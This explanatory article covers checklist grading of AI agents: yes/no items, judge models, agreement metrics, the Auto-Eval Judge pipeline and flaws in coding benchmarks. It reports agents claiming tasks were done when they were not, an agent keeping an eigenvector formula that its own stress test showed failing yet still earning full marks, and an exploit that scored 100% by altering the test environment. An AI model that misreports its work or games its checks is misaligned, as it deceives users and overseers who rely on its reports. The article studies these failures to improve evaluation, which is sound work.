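# Checklist-based grading of AI agents: yes/no questions, cited evidence and a pass or fail

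## What checklist grading is

Checklist grading is a way of deciding whether an AI agent has done its task. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. Someone splits the task into yes/no questions. A second model answers each question and cites evidence from what the agent did or produced, and a rule fixed beforehand turns the answers into a pass or a fail.

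Developers use such grades to compare agents on benchmarks and as the reward in reinforcement learning. The method suits work that a program cannot easily check. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied it on investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. A test script can confirm that a merger model opens and contains numbers, but it can hardly confirm that the model's assumptions agree with the accompanying slides. Experts therefore wrote 67 to 128 questions for each task.

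### An invoice task with one mistake in it

A small, invented office task illustrates checklist grading. A company gives an agent a folder of invoices. The agent must list March spending by supplier in a spreadsheet, email the largest supplier's total to the finance manager, and leave the original invoices unchanged. The largest supplier issued four invoices in March, for 2,500, 2,900, 2,100 and 900, which add up to 8,400. The agent overlooks the last one, dated 31 March, so it enters 7,500 in the spreadsheet, emails that figure to the finance manager and reports "Done".

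Six questions cover the task:

| Item | Question | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the spreadsheet have one row per supplier? | Yes |
| 2 | Does the spreadsheet include every March invoice? | No |
| 3 | Does each total equal the sum of that supplier's March invoices? | No |
| 4 | Did the email go to the finance manager? | Yes |
| 5 | Does the emailed total match the spreadsheet? | Yes |
| 6 | Are the original invoices unchanged? | Yes |

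Four of the six answers are yes, but the finance manager has a figure that is 900 too low. Item 5 is a yes only because the email and the spreadsheet contain the same error. Anyone who compared only those two would miss the error, which can be found only by checking the invoice folder.

### The parts and their names

The *task* is the instruction together with the files and tools the agent starts with. The *trace* is the record that the software running the agent keeps of every message, tool call and tool output (many papers call it a transcript or trajectory). The *final state* is the files, databases and sent messages as they stand when the agent stops. An *artifact* is any one thing the agent produced or changed, such as a spreadsheet, a row in a database or a line in a log.

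Each question on the checklist is an *item*, or a rubric criterion in much of the literature. The model that answers the items is the *judge*. Its answer to one item, met or unmet, is the *item verdict*, and the quotation or location that supports the answer is the *evidence citation*. For item 2, a useful citation would point to the file with the 900 invoice and the spreadsheet row whose total omits it. The *task verdict* is the overall pass or fail that a rule computes from the item verdicts. The invoice task fails if the rule requires every item to be met, but passes if four of the six are enough.

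Each verdict should answer only its own item's question, which is harder for a judge than it sounds. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example from a coding session. A user asks the assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant rightly refuses, but it cites a hidden instruction that it had been told not to mention. The item concerned only whether the assistant had kept its hidden instructions confidential. The judge answered yes because the assistant had protected the key, when the correct answer was no.

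Peng and colleagues chose yes/no answers over scores from 1 to 5 because a graded score needs a scale that somebody has to design and graders have to calibrate themselves to, which leaves more room for taste. A binary label is easier for a second person to reproduce, but it doesn't show how badly an item failed. Item 2 is unmet whether one invoice is missing or fifty are.

### Why "Done" is not proof

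The trace ends with the agent's "Done", but whether the work is finished depends on the spreadsheet, the email and the folder. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by telling the customer the flight is booked. The outcome to check is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this mismatch *false success* and counts it in customer-service simulations, where a program compares the final database with the required one. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had completed an action. The rate was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could check the state. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, though a single domain is weak evidence for this. A second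 benchmark used simulated personal apps and older models such as GPT-4o, and it required agents to report a status at the end. They reported "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

The case most similar to the overlooked invoice comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review folders of files, all small enough for the model to read in full, and used the tool calls to work out which files the agent had read. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen just one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared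 with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

Smyth and colleagues made their folders demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates do not apply to short tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better figure for ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In one session, a user reported missing database tables. The agent did add code to create them, but its claim that the tables would now exist in time was false, because the code discarded every command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

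These findings don't imply that the agent intended to deceive. The invoice agent may have missed a file. An inaccurate report also doesn't prove that the task failed, since an agent can do the work and misdescribe it, or fail and say so. A grader who relies on the report alone has therefore not checked whether the task was done or whether the report is accurate.

Reading the whole trace helps, but the trace may still lack the decisive fact. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text a judge receives often leaves out workspace files, database records and the results of running code. If the agent never opened the 31 March invoice, for example, the invoice amount won't be in the trace. An *agentic judge* can look for such facts by opening files, running code and querying the environment before it answers, whereas other judges rule only on a fixed packet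 of text.

### How to measure a judge

Judges make two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, which is marking an item as unmet when it was met, and a *miss*, which is marking an item as met when it wasn't. Researchers count these errors by comparing the judge's answers with correct answers established by people.

Suppose people have graded 100 items and found 30 unmet. The judge flags 28 items as unmet and is right about 24 of them. It has therefore raised 4 false alarms and made 6 misses, and it has correctly passed the other 66. Six measures summarise this one result:

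| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the judge's unmet verdicts that are right | 24 / 28 | 0.86 |
| Recall | Share of the truly unmet items that the judge finds | 24 / 30 | 0.80 |
| Unmet F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2×24 / (2×24 + 4 + 6) | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share right among unmet items and the share right among met items | (24/30 + 66/70) / 2 | 0.87 |
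| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (24 + 66) / 100 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.90 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) | 0.76 |

The 0.588 in the last row is chance agreement. If the judge and the people had assigned their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "unmet" in 0.28 × 0.30 of cases and on "met" in 0.72 × 0.70.

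Accuracy is the highest score here, and it misleads whenever most items are met. A judge that answered "met" to everything would have an accuracy of 0.70 on these 100 items without finding a single fault. Its unmet F1 and kappa would be 0, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as a coin toss. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of items are met, so the same judge would be 66.3% accurate. The imbalance can also run the other way. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one coding agent met only about 22% of its requirements. A simple judge agreed with the human graders 84% of the time, but answering "unmet" to everything would have scored 78%.

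An F1 score depends on which answer is treated as the positive one. *BankerToolBench* (2026), the benchmark behind the banking tasks, reports an F1 of 0.901 for its grader with "met" as the positive answer. Scored that way, the judge in the 100-item case would get 0.93 instead of 0.83 for the same verdicts, so F1 scores are comparable only when they use the same positive answer.

F1 also moves with the share of unmet items, even when the judge is no better or worse. Give the same judge, with the same error rates, a set in which only 10 items in 100 are unmet. False alarms now come from a larger pool of met items, precision drops to about 0.61, and unmet F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.69. Accuracy, meanwhile, rises to 0.93. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.87. This stability is why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges. Their argument runs through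 what a judge does to a comparison between two agents. If *x* is the true share of unmet items, the share that the judge reports is

recall × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of met items that the judge wrongly flags. A true difference between two agents thus shrinks by the factor (recall − false-alarm rate), a quantity known as Youden's *J*. For the judge above, *J* is 0.80 − 0.057, or 0.74, so a real gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as 7.4. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2 and ranks judges in exactly the same order.

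The argument for balanced accuracy holds for comparing two agents, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. It is less persuasive when someone has to act on each flag. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, with 83 violations among 1,000 responses, balanced accuracy is higher for a judge that finds 63 violations with 133 false alarms than for one that finds 47 with 69. A team that reviews every flag by hand might reasonably choose the second judge. Researchers have not settled on one metric. Dücker and colleagues report unmet F1, while Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy.

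Kappa is best suited to comparing two human graders when neither one's answers can be assumed correct. The two bankers who graded each item for Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of items, with a kappa of 0.82. The two groups of annotators in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to score a judge against known answers, where correcting for chance is irrelevant and kappa, like F1, shifts with the mix of items.

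### From school rubrics to judges of agents

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction made there between holistic grading, which gives one overall judgement, and analytic grading, which scores several dimensions separately. Checklist items are finer still, at an "atomic" level where each criterion is a single proposition that is either true or false. In an early example for language models, *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split 500 written instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. For instance, a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and a summary became eight questions, and a single two-sentence review was enough for a "no". On 50 instructions, three experts agreed more closely when answering such questions than when giving scores from 1 to 5, with a kappa of 0.53 against 0.28.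 The experts always gave the scores first, so some of the gain may come from a second reading. GPT-4's answers to the same questions matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, so a model could plausibly do the grading.

People still had to write the questions by hand. TICK, published by Cook and colleagues in 2024, gave that job to a model as well. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, class TICK among the methods that generate a checklist from the task in one step, while CheckEval starts from quality dimensions defined by experts. All of these methods graded text. In October 2024, Zhuge and colleagues applied checklist grading to agents, using 55 programming tasks, 365 requirements and a judge that could look through the agent's files. Researchers have since begun to study the judges themselves. In 2026, Peng and colleagues released 2,458 human-labelled items from research reports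 and coding traces, and Dücker and colleagues released 2,464 from banking, so that others could test a judge before relying on it.

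## One pipeline followed from task to verdict

Auto-Eval Judge takes a written task and an agent's log and gives a single yes-or-no verdict, without anyone having to write the questions. In *Auto-Eval Judge*, Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025) describe every module and print complete gradings, so a reader can follow a task through each stage and see where it goes wrong. They built the system to remove a limitation of an earlier system, Agent-as-a-Judge.

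### The predecessor and its hand-written requirements

In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Judge on DevAI, a benchmark of small AI-development jobs, such as building a program that recognises emotion in speech. Each job has six or seven requirements on average, and some depend on others. For instance, a chart of the program's errors depends on loading the audio and building the model. The coding agent OpenHands met 42.9% of requirements when each was judged on its own, but 28.7% when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met. It met every requirement on just one job.

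Three experts graded the work of three coding agents. They first worked alone, for 58 hours in total, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. They then spent 28.5 hours debating their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the correct answer.

The judge gathers evidence for one requirement at a time. One module maps the project's files and how they depend on each other. Another uses the folder structure to pick up to five files relevant to the requirement, and a third reads them. A fourth searches the trace for the latest steps that involved those files, along with any error messages. The last module gives all this to a model, which labels the requirement "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and must cite specific code or output.

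The judge's accuracy depended largely on finding the right files. On OpenHands' work, the judge agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements when it had only the final question-answering module. Adding the file map raised agreement to 76%, then reading files raised it to 82%, and picking the relevant ones raised it to 90%. Changing the underlying model mattered much less. Zhuge and colleagues tried four, and agreement ranged from 88% to 93%. DevAI does make the search easy, because many requirements name the file to look in, though item 2 of the invoice task does not.

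The developers dropped three other modules that did not help. A code search lowered agreement from 90% to 86%, perhaps because the projects were too small to need one. A planning module made the evidence less consistent. A memory of earlier verdicts let a mistake in one influence the next, and You et al. cite it as a cautionary case.

The table shows how often each grader agreed with the experts' consensus, in per cent. The plain judge is a single model without the evidence-gathering modules.

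| Grader | MetaGPT's work | GPT-Pilot's work | OpenHands' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no trace | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Plain judge, with trace | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, no trace | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, with trace | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| One expert, average of three | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

With the trace, Agent-as-a-Judge did better than the average expert on all three agents, but worse than the experts' majority vote. The comparison slightly favours the experts, since each of them helped form the consensus. The full grading cost about $31 and took two hours, compared with 86.5 hours of expert time. The plain judge cost almost as much, $30, because nothing selected what it should read.

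Some of the remaining errors came from the judge reading requirements too loosely. One requirement asked the agent to tune two training settings. The judge saw that the program set them and passed the item, but the experts took "tuned" to mean that the values should change during training. In a second published case, an agent made up a dataset instead of using a well-known collection of news articles. According to the text, the judge wrongly accepted the fake, but in the accompanying table the judge rejected it and the human evaluators accepted it, so it isn't clear who was wrong.

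Someone had to write all 365 requirements, and two reviewers then found a moderate number of errors in them. Bhonsle and colleagues object that needing written requirements ties the method to DevAI, because a team with different tasks would first have to write its own.

### Generating the questions

Auto-Eval Judge begins with a *criteria generator*. A model reads the task and writes a short list of yes/no questions, each about a single requirement. It is prompted to keep to what the task explicitly asks and to assume as little as possible. A second model call then removes questions that repeat each other or have little to do with the goal.

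One of the published gradings comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants that often require web browsing. The task asks in which city certain Vietnamese moth specimens, described by a researcher called Kuznetzov, ended up. It wants only the city's name, without abbreviations. The agent answered "St. Petersburg", and the generator wrote three questions:

1. Did the agent give a city name as its answer?
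2. Did it give the name without abbreviations?
3. Did it identify the city that holds the specimens?

The first two items are easy and concern only the form of the answer. The third restates the original task as a question beginning "did it identify". Splitting a task helps when it has parts, as the invoice job does, but when the task is a question with one short answer, all the difficulty stays in one item.

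On a small set of trial tasks, the open model Qwen 2.5 agreed with the correct labels more often than GPT-4o did. Bhonsle and colleagues kept GPT-4o anyway because they read the judge's logs and found that Qwen reasoned poorly and wrote worse questions.

### Finding the "proof"

The agent's trace arrives as one log file, usually over 2,000 lines long. The *artifact content parser* has to find the few lines that matter to each question, and it does so in four steps:

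1. It cuts the log into chunks of 300 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
2. A model summarises each chunk.
3. A small ranking model reads the question alongside each summary and scores how relevant the chunk is. Chunks above a set threshold go through.
4. A model extracts the exact passage from each of those chunks. The paper calls this passage a "proof".

The pipeline uses summaries because a raw log mixes code, web-page markup and ordinary prose, and ranking worked much better on summaries than on the raw chunks. But a detail missing from the summary becomes hard to find. If the invoice agent's log contained a long folder listing, a summary such as "the agent lists the invoice files" would omit the name of the file the agent later skipped.

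The term "proof" also overstates what the parser returns. For the first moth question, it returned part of the agent's plan, including an instruction to find the paper and identify the city, which shows only what the agent meant to do. It also returned some evidence about the specimens, the title of a catalogue that places Kuznetzov's type specimens at the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg.

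### Checking each question

The *criteria check composer* chooses how to verify each question. It first uses a model to classify the question as *factual*, meaning that the answer depends on knowledge from outside the log, or *logical*, meaning that the log is enough. A second call divides the logical questions into *reasoning* and *coding*. Another call checks whether the proof is sufficient and, if it isn't, widens the search to more of the log.

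Reasoning questions go to a single model call. Factual and coding questions go to Magentic-One, a team of agents in which one plans, another writes code, and others browse the web or run programs. Magentic-One also produced the work that Bhonsle and colleagues were grading, so the checker may share the weaknesses of the system it checks.

How the system sorts a question determines how thoroughly it looks for evidence. It treated all three moth questions as reasoning, so it did not search the web. For the third question, the extracted passage placed the specimens in the "ZISP" collection without naming a city. The model correctly supplied the city, St. Petersburg, from memory and answered yes.

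The same thing happened in a published coding example, where the task was to write a function that fills in missing values, standardises a table and draws a chart. The system classed questions such as "did the function return both the table and the chart?" as reasoning, and a model answered them by reading the code. Reading can confirm that the code contains the right lines, but the function can still crash when it runs.

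### One call for the verdict

A final model call receives the task, questions, proofs and answers, and returns one yes or no. The design has no fixed rule for combining the answers, such as requiring every item to be met. In the moth example, the answers were yes, no and yes. The second was no because the checker counted "St." as an abbreviation, and that single unmet item about spelling made the task verdict no. Another call could weigh a similar item differently.

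### What the test showed

Bhonsle and colleagues revised their pipeline six times to reach the tested version. The table tracks these revisions on 11 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which models write functions that use common software libraries.

| Version | Module revised | Problem the developers then found | Agreement on 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | First version | Too many trivial questions | 27% |
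| v1a | Criteria generator | Missing or invalid proofs | 45% |
| v1b | Retrieval of proofs | Failures in checking | 45% |
| v1c | Check composer | Verdict lacked context | 55% |
| v1d | Verdict step | Wrong passes caused by poor questions | 55% |
| v2 | Criteria generator | Proofs from irrelevant parts of the log | 91% |

The largest gain, from six tasks to ten, came when the developers rewrote the question generator for the second time. Eleven tasks are too few to show which module matters most, and the results on ten GAIA tasks were much worse. The agent had completed two of those tasks, and v2 marked both as failures. Its verdicts matched the correct labels on 70% of the ten tasks, whereas marking every task as a failure would have scored 80%.

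The developers then improved retrieval once more and tested v3 on a larger set. From GAIA they took 42 of the 53 easiest questions, leaving out those with images or other non-text attachments. They arranged the runs so that the agent had succeeded on 21 and failed on 21. From BigCodeBench they took 38 tasks, with 28 successes and 10 failures. People assigned the correct labels, using the benchmark's own answers or test cases where these existed. The baseline was GPT-4o, which saw the task and the agent's final output and gave a yes or no.

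| Published figure | GAIA, baseline | GAIA, Auto-Eval Judge | BigCodeBench, baseline | BigCodeBench, Auto-Eval Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.1% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 73.7% |
| Precision | 60.9% | 66.7% | 76.5% | 92.3% |
| Recall | 60.9% | 66.7% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 52.6% | 57.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The accuracy figures correspond to 26 correct verdicts for Auto-Eval Judge against 24 for the other grader on GAIA, and 28 against 24 on BigCodeBench. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size. In the case most favourable to Auto-Eval Judge, the two graders disagreed on only four BigCodeBench tasks and it was right on all four. Even then, if two graders were equally good, one of them would be right on all four one time in eight. For the two GAIA tasks, one of them would be right on both one time in two. A grader that passed all 38 programming tasks would have matched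 Auto-Eval Judge's 28 correct verdicts.

The other numbers in the table are also inconsistent. Precision and recall here treat "pass" as the positive answer, and specificity is the share of failed tasks that the grader correctly fails. With ten failed programming tasks, specificity can only be a multiple of 10%, so 33.3% is impossible. The table also gives both graders the same specificity and the baseline a higher recall. On the same tasks, the baseline must then have the higher accuracy, whatever the mix of passes and failures, but the table lists its accuracy as lower.

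The figures fit better if 26 programming tasks passed and 12 failed. Auto-Eval Judge's accuracy, recall and specificity would then be consistent with each other. The baseline's precision, recall and specificity would also be consistent, but they would imply an accuracy of 78.9%, higher than Auto-Eval Judge's 73.7%. This doesn't prove that the baseline did better, since the error could lie elsewhere, but the table can't support the claim that it did worse.

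The GAIA columns have smaller errors. Auto-Eval Judge's accuracy, recall and specificity match the stated 21 passes and 21 failures, but those counts give a precision of 60.9%, not the reported 66.7%. The baseline's four figures match 23 passes and 19 failures instead.

Even with a corrected table, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the checklist. Auto-Eval Judge read the log and could use tools, while the baseline received only the final output because Bhonsle and colleagues considered the log too long to include. In the DevAI experiments, giving a plain judge the trace raised its agreement on OpenHands' work from 60.4% to 70.8%, about as much as the reported gain on BigCodeBench. It also lowered agreement on MetaGPT's work by 15 points, so the effect of extra material is hard to predict. A fairer test would give both graders the same log and only one of them a checklist.

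### Errors at each stage

The errors that Bhonsle and colleagues describe are more informative than the scores, and the first ones occur when the questions are generated. In one GAIA puzzle, the solver plays Van Helsing, a vampire hunter sent by a count to investigate a village. The generator took the story literally and produced questions about whether the agent had travelled to the village, seen the vampire jump between rooftops and tried to chase it home. No log could contain these events, and the answers would not show whether the agent had solved the puzzle.

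The parser introduced a different error. Magentic-One writes a plan before it starts, and the parser sometimes extracted a line of that plan as proof. The check composer then treated the line as a record of something the agent had done and gave a wrong verdict. In the invoice task, a planned step such as "add up every March invoice" would look like support for item 2, although the agent left out the last one. Confirming that the quotation appears in the log would not expose the mistake, because it does appear there. A separate check would have to determine whether the line records an action.

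These early errors are hard to undo because, in a sequence of modules, a flawed question or extraction limits every judgement that follows. You et al. call this problem "upstream lock-in". The sequence does make errors easier to trace, which let the developers identify a faulty module after each revision.

In a third case, the questions were reasonable but the judge still passed a wrong answer. The task was to take a 2015 paper on menu design, find the author who had published before, and give the title of that author's first paper. The agent gave the wrong title, and the judge passed it because it relied on the agent's log, which was consistent with the answer. Bhonsle and colleagues had kept the judge from solving tasks itself so that its role stayed distinct from the agent's. They concluded from this case that a judge sometimes has to do the task to check the answer.

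Auto-Eval Judge handles only one log file and does not inspect other files the agent produces. The log is a natural place to look when the agent's whole output is a line of text, but on the invoice task the judge would have to assess the spreadsheet from the agent's own record of making it. Bhonsle and colleagues planned to add a module that explores the environment, and newer agentic judges, such as the one tested in *AJ-Bench* (2026), can already interact with the environment.

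## Choosing between exact match, tests and a judged checklist

Some agent tasks don't need a judge. GAIA comes with known answers and BigCodeBench with test cases. Bhonsle and colleagues used these to tell when their judge was wrong. When a task has a known answer or tests, a program can grade the agent directly and more cheaply than a judge, although programs make errors too.

To grade an agent, developers mostly compare its answer with a known string, run tests on its code, inspect the final state with a program, or give a judge a checklist. *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, from Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, lists the conditions each method must meet for its results to be valid.

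### Comparing strings

Exact match compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. A program first *normalises* both, for example by removing spaces, thousands separators and trailing zeros, so that "8,400.00" and "8400" count as equal. The method takes almost no compute and needs only one correct answer per task, but it checks only the agent's final answer.

Normalisation covers only the variants that somebody thought of. "The March total is 8,400" is correct but doesn't match "8400". A common remedy is to accept any answer that contains the right string, but this *substring matching* would also accept "not 8,400", "18,400" or a list of every supplier's total. UIUC Kang Lab therefore requires a substring matcher to handle negation and to withstand answers that list every possibility. The right answer should also be too complex to guess. When the whole answer must match, the task should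 state the expected format, as the moth question did by asking for a city name without abbreviations.

In the invoice task, exact match correctly fails the run because the emailed figure isn't 8,400. But it would give the same result if the agent had picked the wrong supplier or never sent the email. It would also pass a run in which the agent emailed 8,400 after overwriting the original invoices.

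### Running tests on code

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, is based on a GitHub bug report and the change that fixed the bug. The agent receives the report and the old code, and writes a change, called a *patch*. The patch must pass two sets of tests that the agent doesn't receive. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set, the *regression tests*, passes both before and after the original fix and shows whether the patch broke something else.

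These tests take little effort to obtain because the project's programmers already wrote them, and running them needs no model. They show only how the code behaves on the inputs they contain. They can also be too specific, since the programmers wrote them to confirm one fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The tests demanded a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and covered functions that the task description didn't mention in 18.8%.

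In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.

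The audit covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of them hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500.

A later audit, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), did cover all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It gave two models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. It flagged a task only when both models answered no. Where earlier evidence had settled whether the tests were too strict, this procedure flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified overall. In one flagged task, a date-entry widget crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", although the bug report doesn't specify a return value.

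To check their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through in any case, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither model had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% of failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. The 61% is an upper bound on how many of the 2,186 patches were correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer covers.

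OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same tasks for overly strict tests alone, but they had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how many of their flags were false.

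The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may account for some of these passes. A model may also have learned details that the task leaves out. On one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a release of the software.

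Fixing a test that is too lenient can make it too strict, and vice versa. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS developers added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches, but then found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the original fix. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. In the other direction, one of Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests accepts any absolute file path that names a certain program, including wrong paths.

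Sound tests therefore take a lot of expert time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), automated audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags, about two hours per flagged task. The final version keeps 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired, and drops the other 89.

### A rewarded solution that breaks the task's condition

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a task with a weak test from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The task asks for a fast function that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the one of largest magnitude, and its eigenvector. An eigenvector *v* of a matrix *A* is a vector that *A* only stretches, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue, so that *Av* = λ*v*. The task covers real matrices up to 10 × 10 and requires *Av* and λ*v* to agree within the tolerance of a standard numerical check.

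For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the agent's code used the eigenvector (*b*, λ − *a*) whenever *b* was not zero. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only about 16 significant digits. In the counterexample, *a* and *b* are both about −5.4 × 10²³, *c* is −0.53 and *d* is 0.93. The true λ differs from *a* by less than 1, but the numbers a computer can store at that size are about 67 million apart. The computed λ therefore equals *a*, λ − *a* is zero, and the code returns (−1, 0) after scaling. The second entry of *Av* is then 0.53, while the second entry of λ*v* is 0, so the condition fails. NumPy, the standard numerical library that the agent had to beat on speed, returns a vector that satisfies it.

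Terminal-Bench still gave the solution full marks. Both correctness tests started the random number generator from the same point, so they used the same single matrix for each size. The speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but discarded the results without checking them.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task. The evidence supports that label, because the agent kept the formula even after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. The counterexample is extreme, and a task author could reasonably have limited the range of the entries, but this task's author did not.

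The system that found the error combines models with executable checks and saves its evidence in a certificate. In that case, models decided what to test and a program tried 4,083 matrices. Sun and colleagues also tested the system on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both passing and failing attempts. It ranked a passing attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of them, compared with 24 for a grader that used the same model but read only the trace. On two of the other six tasks, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read a clause too literally. In separate tests, using the system to check an agent's claims during the run made the run take about ten times as long.

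### Inspecting the final state with a program

A state check is a program that inspects the final state. It can check details that never appear on a screen, but it can't check how the agent worked unless some record remains.

In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used such checks on 51 tasks in which an agent must get the software behind a research paper running on a fresh machine. For each task, they set up the software by hand, then wrote a script that runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments. One script trains a language model on 64 examples for three steps and requires a file that a core component of the method produces, so an agent that had only made the library importable would fail. The scripts also look for results in alternative locations, so an agent doesn't fail for choosing another folder. All 51 hand-made setups passed, which shows that each script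 accepts at least one correct solution.

For state checks, UIUC Kang Lab requires the accepted results to include every state a successful agent could reach. The check must also cover parts of the environment the agent should have left alone, such as the original invoices in item 6. An agent should not be able to pass by making a trivial change.

Existing benchmarks often fail to meet these conditions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official checks of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, with attempts known to be right or wrong. On 33 tasks, the checks accepted an attempt with one step missing or one value slightly off. On 24 others, the correct outcome involved no change to the database, and an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them. UIUC Kang Lab recommends reporting the score of a do-nothing agent, which would have revealed this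 problem.

A check's result also depends on who controls the machine that runs it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify.

### Giving the checklist to a judge

A judge can accept correct work in a form that nobody anticipated, such as a spreadsheet with suppliers across the top instead of down the side. The evidence available to it depends on whether it has only the trace or is an agentic judge. Somebody still has to write the checklist items, but not a program for each possible layout. Grading each attempt requires a set of model calls.

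That cost can be small. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents repair bugs in 200 web applications, and a model then uses a browser to check whether the bug is gone and whether the rest of the application still works. The check for the bug passed 0.2% of the unrepaired applications and 99.8% of the reference repairs, at an average cost of $0.16. But these were clear cases, and an agent's partial repair may be harder to judge.

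Zhang and colleagues found many more errors in the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use in which one model judge grades all 500 tasks. With the judge's randomness setting at zero, they gave it identical input twice, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. A program that compares two numbers would not make these errors with the 5% limit. UIUC Kang Lab requires evidence of a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and a design that resists manipulation.

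### Code and a judge on the same 120 runs

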